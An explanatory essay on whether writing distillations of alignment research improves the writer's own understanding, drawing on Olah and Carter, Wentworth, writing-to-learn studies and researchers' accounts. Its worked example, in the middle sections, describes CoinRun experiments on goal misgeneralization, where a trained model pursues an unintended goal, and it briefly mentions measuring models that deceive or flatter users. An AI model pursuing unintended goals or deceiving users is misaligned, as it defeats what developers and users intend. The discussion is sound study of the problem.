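# Writing and distillation as ways to clarify one's own thinking about AI alignment

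## What distillation and research debt mean, and what is claimed for them

In AI alignment research, distillation means rewriting a difficult piece of research so that it is easier to understand. The word also refers to the resulting text, so a blog post that explains somebody else's theorem with worked examples is a distillation of that theorem. (Engineers also use the word for training one AI model on another's outputs, an unrelated meaning.) Some people dislike the name because distilling a liquid concentrates it, whereas a good explanation of a dense proof is usually longer than the proof, since it adds examples and diagrams and explains the same point in a second way. Newcomers to the field often hear that they should write distillations for their own benefit as well as their readers', on the theory that trying to explain an idea exposes whatever the writer has not understood.

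Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Part of the research resembles ordinary experimental science. Researchers measure how often a model deceives or flatters its users, change something in its training, and measure again. Another part is closer to philosophy, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls it conceptual research in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. It includes identifying threats, sharpening notions such as agency, and criticising safety plans that nobody can yet test. People judge such work by thinking and arguing about it, and no later result settles who was right. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, likewise find that much of the work of reducing AI risk has to rely on argument because nobody could practically verify the answers.

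Even alignment experiments need arguments to connect their results to the real case. As Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, nobody can safely give a dangerous system the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers therefore test stand-ins, such as weaker models or questions designed to catch dishonesty, and reason from the results to how a dangerous system would behave. In physics, later experiments corrected mistakes like the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, since wrongly judging a dangerous system safe could put it into use before anybody caught the error.

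Experienced people also disagree about which work is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score proposals for empirical work, which ought to be the easier kind to judge, and estimated how often two researchers would prefer the same proposal out of a pair. Before any discussion the figure was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. It rose to 68% after the researchers had discussed their disagreements and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that people felt strongly confident about. Some of the disagreements were about substance, but others arose because somebody had misread the proposal the first time.

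The advice to write is appealing in AI alignment because trying to explain an argument to another person is one of the few ways to check it. Someone with a muddled argument about how a future AI system would behave may go years without finding out, whereas a programmer with a wrong idea of how a program works will often find out when it crashes.

### Research debt

The terms "distillation" and "research debt" come from Chris Olah and Shan Carter's *Research Debt* (2017), an essay in the online machine-learning journal *Distill*. The essay compares reaching the frontier of a subject to climbing a mountain. Olah and Carter think most of the climb is debt, left by earlier researchers who could have made the climb easier and didn't, though researchers tend to treat it as a rite of passage. "Research debt" is an analogy with technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now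 and create more work later.

The AI Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page, on a website where many alignment researchers publish, reproduces their list of the forms this debt takes:

- **Poor exposition.** No good explanation of an important idea exists, so each newcomer has to struggle with it afresh.
- **Undigested ideas.** The idea is still in its rough first state, without the analogies and language that would make it easy.
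- **Bad abstractions and notation.** A field gets stuck with whatever formalism somebody happened to invent first. Their example is the convention that gives an object with extra electrons a negative charge.
- **Noise.** Papers arrive faster than anyone can sort them, and most explain themselves badly. Olah and Carter think this is how experts mainly experience the debt.

The second item, undigested ideas, matters most for whether writing helps the writer, but it is ambiguous, as Olah and Carter acknowledge. An idea may be undigested because nobody has thought it through, in which case writing the explanation might teach its inventor something. Or the inventor may have a much better version in mind but never have published it, because doing so earns little credit. Writing the explanation then only helps other people catch up.

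Their argument for paying off the debt is economic. Getting an idea from one person to another takes effort, which they call interpretive labour, and the explainer and the audience can split that effort in different ways. Suppose that N researchers all want to follow one another's work. Each spends *a* hours explaining their own ideas and *b* hours understanding each colleague's. Each person's cost is then roughly

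*a* + *bN*

In a group of N people, each person spends about *a* + *b*N hours, where *a* is the time spent explaining their own work and *b* is the time spent understanding each colleague's explanation. (There are strictly N − 1 colleagues, but the difference hardly matters in a large group.) A more careful explanation raises *a* and lowers *b*. Suppose everyone in a group of 20 spends 10 hours explaining, and each explanation takes a colleague 5 hours to understand. Each person then spends 10 + 5 × 20 = 110 hours. If 20 hours of explaining cuts the time to understand to 3 hours, the total falls to 20 + 3 × 20 = 80. In a group of two, the careful approach takes longer, at 26 hours against 20, and the two approaches take the same time in a group of five.

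The same calculation gives a limit on how large a field can grow before its members lose track of each other. Someone with 200 hours a year to keep up with others' work can follow a group of 38 on the hasty figures, or 60 on the careful ones. In a larger group, people specialise and the field fragments. The multiplier can be very large for one author with a public audience. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saves nearly 30 hours in total.

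Almost all of this concerns readers. In the formula, *a* is effort the writer spends only so that others need less effort to understand the idea. If writing the explanation also improved the writer's own understanding, that benefit would offset part of *a*, and a careful explanation could be worth writing even if nobody read it. Olah and Carter leave this benefit out of the model. They come close to it in a short passage headed "Clear Thinking", where they write that being unable to explain an idea well is often a sign of not understanding it as well as one could. They add that better notation and abstractions help people think as well as learn, since part of thinking is a conversation with oneself.

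That is the only argument given that distillation helps the writer, and it comes without evidence. Failing to explain something may be a sign of not understanding it, but a smooth explanation can still be wrong. A bad explanation also doesn't always mean the writer is confused, because some people know their subject and write badly.

Another passage is slightly at odds with the idea that distilling makes people better researchers. Olah and Carter say that so few researchers do it because it mostly isn't worth their while to divert energy from pursuing results. If explaining reliably led to better results, good researchers would have a selfish reason to do more of it. This is weak evidence, since people neglect plenty of things that would help them, but it suggests that in 2017 Olah and Carter thought of distillation chiefly as a service to others. They wanted the field to recognise that service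 as a real contribution, with jobs and places to learn the craft.

### Wentworth's call for distillers

Five years later, in *Call For Distillers* (2022), John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose own posts are heavy with mathematics, asked for people to do this work in alignment. He complained that many technical researchers in the field write up their ideas badly, and that even the better writers lose time doing it. As an example, he cited one of his own posts, which shows that two definitions of an abstraction are equivalent. It came out about two months after he had the rough mathematics because explaining it took so much work, and he still didn't think much of the explanation. He describes those two months only as a delay and doesn't mention learning anything about the mathematics during them.

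Wentworth described two distillation jobs. An independent distiller works alone from published research, explaining its purpose, inventing new examples, and reducing an argument to its core intuitive story. His example was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment, though for a more popular audience than Wentworth had in mind. An adjunct distiller works directly with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking and why. This saves the researchers time and lets outsiders see what they are doing, and a well-chosen example may speed up the research. Wentworth's example of an adjunct distiller was Mark Xu, who had worked with the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano.

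Both jobs call for someone who can come up with examples while reading or discussing mathematics, find the core story in an argument, and convey it in words or drawings. The distiller also has to do most of the work of bridging the gap between researcher and reader. Adjuncts must write quickly and often, without perfectionism, while independents must manage without a researcher on hand. Wentworth thought independents would be limited by their ability to find examples and intuitions, and adjuncts by the supply of researchers willing to take them on.

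The first two skills on that list seem to describe a mathematician. One commenter on the post wondered how anybody could come up with useful mathematics without already having examples and an intuitive story in mind.

Wentworth presented distilling as a possible step towards research. He believed Xu had taken it up in order to do technical research later, called this a pretty good strategy, and expected it to become a common path. He also told beginners that distillations are easy to show to others, so a few good ones could support a grant application. He did not say whether the practice, getting to know established researchers, or the portfolio would be what helped someone become a researcher. A student distillation contest followed the same month. One reader, looking back on the wave of distillations, thought some were great and many mediocre. Wentworth came to agree with a critic that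 his call for distillers had missed the main bottleneck, which was that hardly anyone knows how to produce a great explanation.

### Is distilling a different job from research?

One commenter doubted that distillation and research are separate activities, because researchers also read something, get confused and gradually resolve the confusion, but don't write down how. And someone who sets out only to teach a result may find a mistake in the original work, which is original research. Another commenter blamed the distinction on treating alignment like mathematics, with the theorem as the unit of work. On this view, if much of the field is instead a long argument across blogs, papers and talks, with objections and retractions, then clarifying what somebody meant is part of the research.

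A third commenter replied that they thought a fairly large group of people want to become alignment researchers but would not be good enough to do it very effectively. The commenter suggested that many of them might do more good as distillers.

Olah and Carter had already rejected a similar view. They argue that a good explanation often transforms an idea rather than just polishing it. This can take as much effort and deep understanding as the original discovery, so a field cannot hand distillation over to less skilled non-experts. The two positions don't flatly contradict each other, because someone can be better at explaining than at discovering and still be an expert. But if Olah and Carter are right about how much understanding distillation takes, there must be fairly few people who are too weak for research but can distil it well. The commenter also said that an explainer may find an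 error in the original, which would mean the two jobs can overlap, but gave no example, so it is unclear how often this happens.

A mathematician in the same discussion compared two fields from firsthand experience. In arithmetic geometry, by this account, authors are expected to explain their work thoroughly. In enumerative geometry, incomplete explanations are standard, which sometimes lets people move faster but leaves gaps in the foundations that cause trouble later. The mathematician argued that authors who never write out the details can miss critical points in them, but conceded that this was a complaint about rigour more than about explanation, and that not all colleagues would share it. Still, this argument is more specific about what writing does for the writer than anything in Wentworth's post.

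A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who signs as grant drew a different conclusion from the overlap. Because the skills are so similar, most people who could become good distillers become researchers instead, for the status or the impact. What remains for newcomers is the good-but-not-great explanation, which is still useful if somebody senior checks it for errors, and which is a great way to "build and demonstrate skill". Those two verbs belong to different theories. If writing builds skill, the writer ends up better than before. If it demonstrates skill, the writer was able all along and other people can now see it. (Even the demonstration can misfire. One commenter floated a plan to rewrite a handbook chapter on ageing in livelier language, crediting the original author, on a forum for academics, and met a storm of accusations of plagiarism.)

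### Three claims and the evidence each would need

People who recommend distillation as a way to improve one's own thinking may mean any of three things.

The **diagnostic claim** is that writing an explanation shows the writer what they do not understand. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate their understanding of an idea, then having half of them write an explanation while the other half reread the source for the same length of time. Everyone would then rate their understanding again and take a test. If the claim is true, the writers' second ratings should match their test scores more closely than the rereaders' do. A fall in the writers' confidence would not be enough to support the claim, because writing is hard and may lower the confidence even of people who understood the idea well.

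The **learning claim** is that writing an explanation improves the writer's understanding. This doesn't follow from the diagnostic claim, because a writer might discover a gap and not fix it. Testing the learning claim requires randomly assigning people to write or do something else, then comparing their test scores, preferably some weeks later. The choice of alternative matters because an afternoon of writing about a theorem will surely teach more than an afternoon off. A student would want to know whether it also teaches more than an afternoon of solving problems with the theorem or arguing about it with a colleague.

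The **training claim** is that practice at such writing makes people better at original research. *Call For Distillers* at most hints at it. *The benefits of distillation in research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a mechanism. A researcher with a hard problem looks for similar problems that others have solved and tries to adapt their methods. On this account, research taste is knowing where to look, and distilling helps people retrieve ideas faster, which lets them try more framings of the problem. This is plausible, but it depends on transfer, meaning improvement on a task other than the one practised. Explaining a known result and finding a new one are different tasks, so a test on the explained material would not show whether someone had become better at finding new results. The evidence would have to come from the research that people went on to do, perhaps years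 later, and somebody would have to judge its quality. Baig and colleagues found 53% agreement among experienced researchers, which suggests how noisy those judgements could be.

Selection effects are a further difficulty, and they affect the training claim most. A selection effect is a difference that arises from who took part in something rather than from what taking part did to them. If a distillation course accepts 20 of its 100 applicants, for example, 8 of those 20 (40%) might be working as researchers two years later, compared with 8 of the 80 who were rejected (10%). But the organisers picked the strongest applicants, so perhaps the same 8 would have become researchers without the course. The effect of the course is the difference between what happened to the participants and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without it. In this invented example,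 the effect could be anything from nothing to very large.

Nobody can observe how the 20 participants would have done without the course, so the usual remedy is a lottery. If organisers draw 20 people at random from 40 acceptable applicants, the other 20 provide a fair estimate of this. Organisers who don't use a lottery can compare the people they narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected, or measure everyone's ability beforehand and adjust for it, but both methods are less conclusive. A list of successful former participants, with no comparison group, is equally consistent with the course improving people's skills and with it only selecting people who were already able. The difference might not matter to funders, because a cheap way of spotting able people is useful to them in either case. It matters more to a beginner choosing between three months of distilling and three months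 of attempting original research.

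## How writing an explanation could reveal a gap in understanding

A person can read an argument, agree with all of it, and feel that they understand it without ever having to reconstruct it. Psychologists call the tendency to overestimate one's understanding of how things work the illusion of explanatory depth. Writing an explanation can reveal a gap in understanding only if it involves some task that reading does not, and people with the gap tend to get stuck on that task.

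Klein (1999), in *Reopening inquiry into cognitive processes in writing-to-learn*, reviewed four hypotheses about how writing might help people learn. Writers may come up with knowledge as they phrase it. They may reread their text and draw new inferences from it. They may relate ideas because they are following the conventions of a genre, such as the argument essay. Or they may set goals for the text, such as convincing a sceptic, and have to solve problems about the subject to meet them. All four could be true at once. Klein thought that research had supported the genre hypothesis and gave the others only tentative or indirect support. Writing had generally positive effects on learning, but they were inconsistent and nobody knew why, so a good theory should also predict when writing will not help.

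### One claim in three drafts

Suppose somebody is explaining reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns an AI system a reward. The first draft contains this sentence:

> A model rewarded for reaching a goal will come to want that goal.

Suppose a writer claims that a model rewarded for reaching a goal will want that goal. This could mean that the model will usually repeat what earned the reward, or that it will keep pursuing the goal in situations it has never seen. In conversation, people switch between these meanings as objections come up, often without noticing. Once the claim is written down, the writer can check whether they meant "will" and "want". *Write to Think*, a short online essay, describes this using two senses of "fix". Writing sets an idea in place, and the writer can then repair it.

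Next the writer tries to put the argument in order: the model gets a reward when it reaches the goal, the reward strengthens whatever the model was doing, and therefore the model comes to want the goal. The last step doesn't follow, since what the model was doing may only have happened to lead to the goal. *Write to Think* compares this to showing one's work on a maths test, where a flaw in the logic goes unnoticed until the premises are written out. But the writer could easily write down all three steps and still miss the gap, because "therefore" reads smoothly even when the conclusion doesn't follow.

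The second draft adds an example. In a simple video game, a character runs from left to right past obstacles to collect a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level. After training, the model collects the coin every time. The writer meant this to illustrate the claim, but a model that ignored the coin and ran right would have done equally well. Only moving the coin would show whether the model had learned to collect it or to run right. The figures below are illustrative and assume that a model that ignores the coin never touches it once it has been moved.

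| What the model has learned | Coins collected in training (coin at the right-hand end) | Coins collected after somebody moves the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 100% | 100% |
| Go right | 100% | 0% |

So the writer has to change the claim:

> A model rewarded for reaching a goal will learn to do something that earns the reward in training. If pursuing a different goal would have earned just as much reward, the training does not determine which of the two the model will pursue outside training.

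This case comes from a real experiment with *CoinRun*, a game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced with the coin at the far right of every level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a model on the game and then moved the coin. The model generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a model keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

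Bereiter, Burtis and Scardamalia (1988), in *Cognitive Operations in Constructing Main Points in Written Composition*, describe the same process: a writer looks for an example of a belief to strengthen an argument, the search leads them to revise the belief, and the revision changes what they are trying to argue. Not every example leads to a revision. A robot that earns rewards for cleaning and comes to want clean rooms would have fit the writer's first draft and exposed no gap. The coin example helped because it was specific enough for someone to imagine moving the coin.

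A reader of the third draft might ask whether a model that misses a moved coin is pursuing something else or just plays badly in an unfamiliar level. Missed coins alone can't show which. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses this in similar games by also scoring the models on the unintended goal, to check that they still pursue it competently. The essayist and investor Paul Graham (2022) thinks writers can raise such questions themselves by pretending to be a neutral reader who knows only what is on the page. He says he usually finds problems when he does this. But the method can only turn up objections the writer can think of.

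Finally, a writer can return to a text after forgetting what they meant, when they have only the words to go on. Graham often spends two weeks on an essay and rereads drafts 50 times. In *Writing forces sharper understanding*, Andy Matuschak also recommends comparing new notes with old ones, which can show what a new piece of work leaves out.

In *The relationship between students' writing process, text quality, and thought process quality*, Holdinga, Janssen and Rijlaarsdam (2021) asked 15 Dutch pupils to think aloud while writing, and teachers ranked the pupils' thinking separately from the finished texts. In a philosophy assignment, pupils who reread their own text more often tended to rank higher for thinking, but a history assignment showed no such overall relationship. About three quarters of the rereading was to work out what to write next, and only a quarter was to check what was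 already there. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and the study can't tell us whether rereading improves thinking or good thinkers reread more.

### Knowledge telling and knowledge transforming

The education researchers Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia theorize that writing won't reveal gaps in understanding when the writer is only **knowledge telling**. This means retrieving an idea from memory in response to the topic or type of text, checking that it seems appropriate, writing it down, and using it as the cue for the next idea. The text mostly follows the order of the writer's memory. In **knowledge transforming**, the writer works on problems about the subject (what do I believe, and is it consistent?) together with problems about the text (how do I convince this reader?). A problem of one kind creates a problem of the other, as when the search for a convincing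 example of the coin claim led to doubt about the claim.

The theory predicts that knowledge telling will leave the writer's ideas mostly unchanged. Bereiter and colleagues point out that a writer familiar with the topic and genre can still produce sensible, well-formed text this way, while thinking only about finding enough to say and how to say it. Similarly, a distiller who restates a paper section by section could produce an accurate, readable text without ever asking whether the argument works.

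Bereiter and colleagues looked for the two processes by having 36 schoolchildren and six adults think aloud while planning an essay on whether children should choose their school subjects. Writers who planned a main point that hardly went beyond answering the question typically reached it in about 15 seconds, while those who planned a more developed point typically took over six minutes. Raters also counted how many of six kinds of planning each writer used, such as reviewing the whole plan or checking whether the ideas fitted together. Writers with the simplest points used an average of 0.17 kinds, and those with the most distinctive points used 4.75.

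The four most distinctive points all came from adults, who differ from children in many ways besides how they plan. Among writers at the same level of schooling, planning was still related to better points, but less strongly. In a second experiment, eight Grade 5 students, about ten years old, each read a statement presented as their essay's main point, though it highlighted a minor one. Seven of them thought it expressed their main point more clearly than their essay had, perhaps because they had never settled on a main point.

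In an earlier experiment, Bereiter and Scardamalia (1985) asked 151 pupils to write instructions for a new game, after showing some of them a video of the confusion that inadequate instructions cause. The results fitted the knowledge-telling model, in which thinking about an audience can affect what an immature writer writes in only limited ways. If adults new to a field write this way too, telling them to keep the reader in mind may not help much.

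None of these experiments measured whether anybody understood the topic better afterwards. Baaijen and Galbraith (2018), in *Discovery Through Writing*, make this their main criticism of earlier research, which had assumed that skilled writers' understanding grew as they solved problems and produced good texts. Their study recorded writers' keystrokes and asked them directly about their understanding. Gains in understanding were associated with producing sentences spontaneously and with revising the text as a whole, but these two processes had opposite relationships with text quality. An earlier thesis, *The development of understanding through writing* (Baaijen, 2012), found that text quality was generally unrelated to growth in understanding. Writers were more likely to report such growth when they had settled only an overall goal beforehand than when they had made an outline.

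Galbraith and Baaijen (2018), in *The Work of Writing*, see a basic conflict between working out what one thinks and organising it for a reader. If they are right, a distillation's polish is a poor guide to whether its author learned anything, and distillers may benefit from writing a separate draft for each purpose. These studies relied on writers' own judgement of their understanding, though, and that judgement can be wrong.

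Knowledge telling may be more useful than the theory implies. In *Cognitive Processes in Writing-to-Learn*, Peters (2025) had 78 students read a passage about solar activity and then, without looking at it again, write either an essay or everything they could remember. The second task is almost pure knowledge telling, yet students in both groups rated their knowledge lower afterwards. In another experiment, with 116 students, ratings fell further among those who wrote than among those who only thought about what they would write. These students may have discovered only how much they had forgotten, which someone distilling a paper with it open in front of them would not. When Peters asked students to combine two passages into one essay, their ratings did not fall in this way.

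### Graham's stronger claim

Graham argues that if writing ideas down always makes them more precise and more complete, then nobody who hasn't written about a topic has fully formed ideas about it. He adds that someone who never writes has no fully formed ideas about anything nontrivial, and won't notice because unwritten ideas feel complete. He considers writing necessary for a fully formed idea, but far from sufficient for a correct one.

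His evidence is mostly his own experience. He had written about two subjects he knew well, programming in Lisp and starting companies, and both times he had to explain things before he consciously realised them. He also says that half the ideas in an essay will come to the writer while writing it, and in *Writing, Briefly* he recommends publishing online partly because an audience makes people write more and so have more ideas. But a writer could have more ideas without discovering that an old one was flawed, or the reverse.

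Graham acknowledges that people can play chess and do some mathematics in their heads. He suggests that they are in effect putting ideas into words mentally, and he counts composing a paragraph on a walk as writing. This broad definition protects his thesis, but it reduces his advice to putting ideas into exact words somewhere, and nobody else can tell who has done that. He also concedes that the best way to explore ideas about architecture is presumably to build buildings, and maintains only that an architect would still learn something new from writing. A beginner could accept that and still learn more by spending the time on something else.

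The inference also has a problem. Graham doubts that anyone can know a topic so well that they wouldn't learn more from trying to explain it. But then a second essay on the same topic would improve the ideas again, which means they weren't fully formed after the first. By this standard nobody has fully formed ideas, including people who write constantly. It is still believable, though much less shocking, that people who write about a topic usually have more precise ideas about it than they would have had otherwise.

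### Why a messy draft doesn't prove a muddled idea

Muddled ideas usually produce muddled text, at least at first, but text can also be muddled because writing is hard. Baaijen's thesis borrows the phrase "juggling constraints" to describe how writers must think about the subject, what the audience already knows, the conventions of the genre, and the current sentence all at the same time. Some people find that the more they know about a subject, the messier their writing about it gets, because they have to put a web of connected facts into a linear order. A writer who takes every awkward paragraph as a sign of confusion may abandon a correct idea.

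An invented example shows how much someone can learn from a messy draft. Suppose a beginner has 100 ideas, half of them muddled. Messy drafts come from 45 of the muddled ideas and, because writing is hard, from 30 of the clear ones too. So 45 of the 75 messy drafts (60%) contain a muddled idea, which is only a little higher than the 50% rate among all the beginner's ideas. A clean draft is more informative, since only 5 of the 25 (20%) contain a muddled idea.

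Now suppose a fluent writer has the same 100 ideas, half of them muddled, and produces messy drafts from 15 of the muddled ones and 10 of the clear ones. A messy draft still means a 60% chance of a muddled idea. But 35 of the 75 clean drafts (47%) now contain one, so a clean draft is almost no evidence that the idea is clear. If real writers resemble this one, improving one's prose could weaken distillation as a test of understanding. A distiller can also get fluent prose by keeping the source's phrases and order, or by having a large language model (LLM) write it.

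### Quicker ways to find the same gap

A colleague who heard the first draft might have asked "how do you know it wants the coin?" within a minute. Graham considers writing a stricter test than talking, because the writer has to settle on one sequence of words and can't rely on tone of voice to carry meaning. But a colleague can ask a question that would never have occurred to the writer. Working through exercises with known answers can also reveal mistakes that writing misses, since someone who has misunderstood a theorem may still write readable paragraphs about it but will often get the exercise wrong.

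Experiments exposed several faults in the coin example that redrafting might never have uncovered. One is the 0% in the table. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a model trained with the coin at the right-hand end still collected a moved coin in 59.13% of levels. This is weak evidence that the model learned to pursue coins, because a simple program that chose only rightward moves collected the coin in 55.50%. A moved coin often lies in the path of anything heading right. The small difference may come from the trained model being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

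The third draft has a subtler fault, since it implies that the problem arises when two goals earn equal rewards in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained a model to find cheese in a maze, placing the cheese at random within a region around the top right-hand corner. Heading for the corner no longer always worked, but the model kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In the coin game, by contrast, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels helped a great deal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the model to cope with coins anywhere. How much variety a model needs depends on the game and the training method, so it can't be worked out by phrasing the explanation more carefully.

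Even "go right" was a guess, because a model heading for the wall at the end of the level would have behaved the same way. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall the model could pass through. The model kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

Somebody still had to think of moving the coin and softening the wall, and writing out the rival explanations is one way to come up with such experiments. When an experiment is easy to run, a researcher will probably learn more from writing a page of notes and running it than from polishing an essay. Much conceptual alignment research has no such experiment, so the realistic alternatives to writing are mostly conversation and working through small cases by hand.

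### Distillation as a source of new framings

Jonas Hallgren's *The benefits of distillation in research* focuses more on where new ideas come from than on gaps in understanding. Hallgren pictures each area of alignment research as a stack of perspectives that a stuck researcher can search. Distillation can help in three ways. Summarising an area shortens the stack, leaving less to search. Clarifying a perspective makes its uses more obvious. Re-examining old work can produce a new perspective, usually as a list of open questions. Hallgren says this last kind of distillation is a way to look for the right question and doesn't supply the solution.

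In the main example, a researcher is stuck on a problem in infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty that no single set of probabilities can capture. The researcher turns to research on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows. Most of the perspectives there don't help, but one recasts the problem as detecting when a network's internal workings have changed too much, which suggests different mathematics that might solve it.

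The coin example fits the model reasonably well. Once the writer has asked which goals would earn the same reward, they can ask the same question about other kinds of training. But Hallgren invented the infra-Bayesian case and warns that the essay's examples are not serious proposals. The essay's real examples show distillation helping readers rather than the writer. General relativity has become easier to learn since Einstein, and a survey of alignment organisations helps people find their way around the field. To support the claim about new framings, Hallgren would need a case in which somebody made more progress on a problem because distilling a piece of work had changed how they saw it.

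## What alignment researchers report about their own writing

In *Learning By Writing*, Holden Karnofsky explains how he goes from never having heard of a topic to having detailed opinions on it. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, organises his learning around writing and reads only in order to write. His example comes from history, but the method should suit conceptual alignment research too.

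### Writing before one knows much

He starts by picking a claim that might be true and would be important if it were. In his example, the claim is that human life has steadily got better throughout history. He reads one to three of the most prominent pieces on it and talks to people who know more than he does. Then, much earlier than most people would, he writes down what he thinks and defends it aggressively. In his first attempt, he argued that life had kept improving, that good records covered only the last few hundred years, and that there was no evidence that hunter-gatherers had lived well. He says this kind of defence generally fails almost immediately.

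Next he looks for weaknesses in what he has written by finding people who disagree and noting every statement he has made without really examining both sides. In the example, all his charts of progress came from books that might have left out contrary charts. He had also only skimmed the critics of the claim that hunter-gatherers were violent, and violence was only one part of their lives anyway. He picks a weakness like this, reads until his opinion shifts, rewrites the claim, and repeats the process.

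Sometimes he argues for the other side before anything has convinced him of it. In this case he switched to claiming that hunter-gatherers had good gender relations and mental health, and that agriculture ruined both. He now thinks both this view and his earlier one were wrong. After more rounds he concluded that gender relations before agriculture seem to have been bad, though the evidence is far from conclusive, and that hunter-gatherers were violent, but violence probably got worse after farming began and fell only later. He shows a draft to other people once he can no longer easily find faults in it.

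Karnofsky writes first and reads the evidence later because a question like "has life got better?" breaks up into many smaller ones, about each measure of well-being in each period. With ten measures and five periods (invented numbers), there are 50 questions, which would take 500 hours at 10 hours of reading each. Once he had written that many charts showed improvement over the last few centuries, he could see that learning about hunter-gatherers might overturn his claim, while studying any one chart closely would hardly affect it.

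In the coin example, the writer found a fault by thinking about their own sentence. Karnofsky's drafts mostly showed him which facts he was missing, and he then got them from other people's research. He also says the early defence can happen in conversation instead of on paper, so committing to a definite claim may matter more than writing it down.

His account does directly support the diagnostic claim. After reading, he constantly feels that he knows what he thinks, then notices as soon as he starts writing that he doesn't. But he also describes drawbacks. He can't predict when a project will finish, and he often realises after a long investigation that most of it was unnecessary. Half the time he ends up agreeing with the experts or with conventional wisdom. By then he at least knows the reasons, but a beginner who only needed the answer could have asked an expert.

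A distiller starts with someone else's claim and usually assumes it is right. Following Karnofsky's method would be closer to reviewing a paper than explaining it, because the distiller would have to draft a summary after a quick read, mark whatever they had taken on trust, and perhaps try writing an argument that the paper is wrong.

### Writing up one's own results

Researchers who run experiments have to decide when to stop and write up their findings. Neel Nanda (2025) gives advice on this in *How I Think About My Research Process*, drawing on his experience supervising more than 20 papers. Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour. He divides a project into four stages and calls the last one distillation, meaning writing up one's own findings.

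| Stage | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Choose a problem | Extend an existing paper, or take a mentor's suggestion |
| Exploration | Gain information | What changes inside an LLM when developers train it to chat? |
| Understanding | Convince yourself of a key hypothesis | Does the model store a summary of the user's message at the marker that ends the user's turn? |
| Distillation | Compress the findings into a few rigorous claims and communicate them | A short list of claims, each with evidence that would persuade a sceptic |

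Nanda thinks people often undervalue the last stage, the write-up. They see it as time taken from research and leave it until the last minute, whereas he typically tells the people he supervises to start a month before a conference deadline. Persuading a sceptic is harder than persuading yourself, partly because the sceptic hasn't seen everything you have. Researchers who try to set out their evidence for such a reader often notice holes in the argument and experiments they should have run. He adds that people often say they didn't really understand their project until they wrote it up.

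Starting a month ahead matters because the problems that writing exposes take time to fix. Suppose a researcher realises while drafting that a simpler explanation could account for the results, and that ruling it out would take two weeks of experiments. Someone who started a month ahead can run them, learn whether the result is true, and change the conclusion if necessary, while someone who started three days ahead can only admit the problem in the paper or hope that nobody notices.

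Writing may not be the only reason researchers find flaws at this stage, though. Nanda also tells them to spend a lot of time trying to break their own conclusions, by asking what else could explain the data and which experiment would distinguish between the explanations. They could do that with a colleague at a whiteboard early in the project, but perhaps they don't look for flaws until a deadline makes them.

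Other people make the opposite mistake and aim at a paper from the start. Nanda warns that this can warp their thinking. They may choose questions that look good over important ones, or collect evidence that reviewers like instead of evidence that would do more to establish the truth. If the results are messier than expected, they have a reason to deny it when they ought to go back to an earlier stage. Karnofsky's early drafts mostly avoid this danger because nobody else sees them. A beginner who writes distillations to support a grant application, as Wentworth suggested, has to worry about it more.

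Karnofsky and Nanda disagree about how early to form a hypothesis. Karnofsky tries to have one at all times. Nanda thinks beginners often get stuck because they believe they should already have one, when they are still exploring and don't yet know what to ask. He would rather they ran lots of quick experiments and kept a document of the most interesting results. The best approach may depend on the subject. Somebody investigating history can find published evidence for and against almost any guess, so even a bad guess gives them something to read. There may be nothing to read about a new network, and an hour of experiments will probably teach a researcher more than an hour of defending a guess.

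Nanda thinks people learn to choose directions and decide what to do next by trying things, making predictions and seeing what happens, and that a good mentor can make this much faster. He doesn't make the training claim. He drafted the post with an LLM's help, so he evidently doesn't think all the value lies in composing the sentences.

### Writing to learn a field

The most direct testimony that explaining other people's ideas is a good way to learn them is a comment on Wentworth's call for distillers, apparently by Steven Byrnes. After deciding to learn about alignment, he spent the first few months writing unoriginal teaching material, which he called a great way to learn. More recently, he had spent much of five months on explanatory writing instead of new research. He suspected he had learned more from writing it than anyone else would from reading it.

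The dates fit Byrnes. According to *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*, a page on his website, he has studied AGI safety since 2019 and published a 15-post introduction to his research between January and May 2022. Wentworth's call came out that April, while Byrnes was still publishing the series.

The comparison with readers is less impressive than it sounds, because Byrnes spent far more time on the series than a reader would. Much of five months might be 600 hours of work. He later turned the series into a 200-page PDF, which a careful reader might finish in 20 hours (he mentions the PDF in *My AGI safety research* (2025), his review of that year). Even if he had learned only a tenth as much per hour as the reader, he would have learned three times as much in total. He doesn't compare the writing with 600 hours of some other kind of study.

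Rohin Shah's time records come closer to measuring what a writer gets out of writing. His *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) covers a year of sending out weekly summaries of alignment papers, with his opinions of them. He spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter and estimated that 300 to 400 of those were extra. He would have spent the rest reading and summarising papers anyway.

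Each issue of the newsletter took Shah about 15 hours throughout the year. At first he wanted to read and summarise a lot of papers for his own benefit, so the newsletter added only 4 to 5 hours to his week. By the end of the year he was less inclined to read so many, and it added 8 to 10. So he would have done about 70% of the work even without the newsletter at the start, and about 40% a year later.

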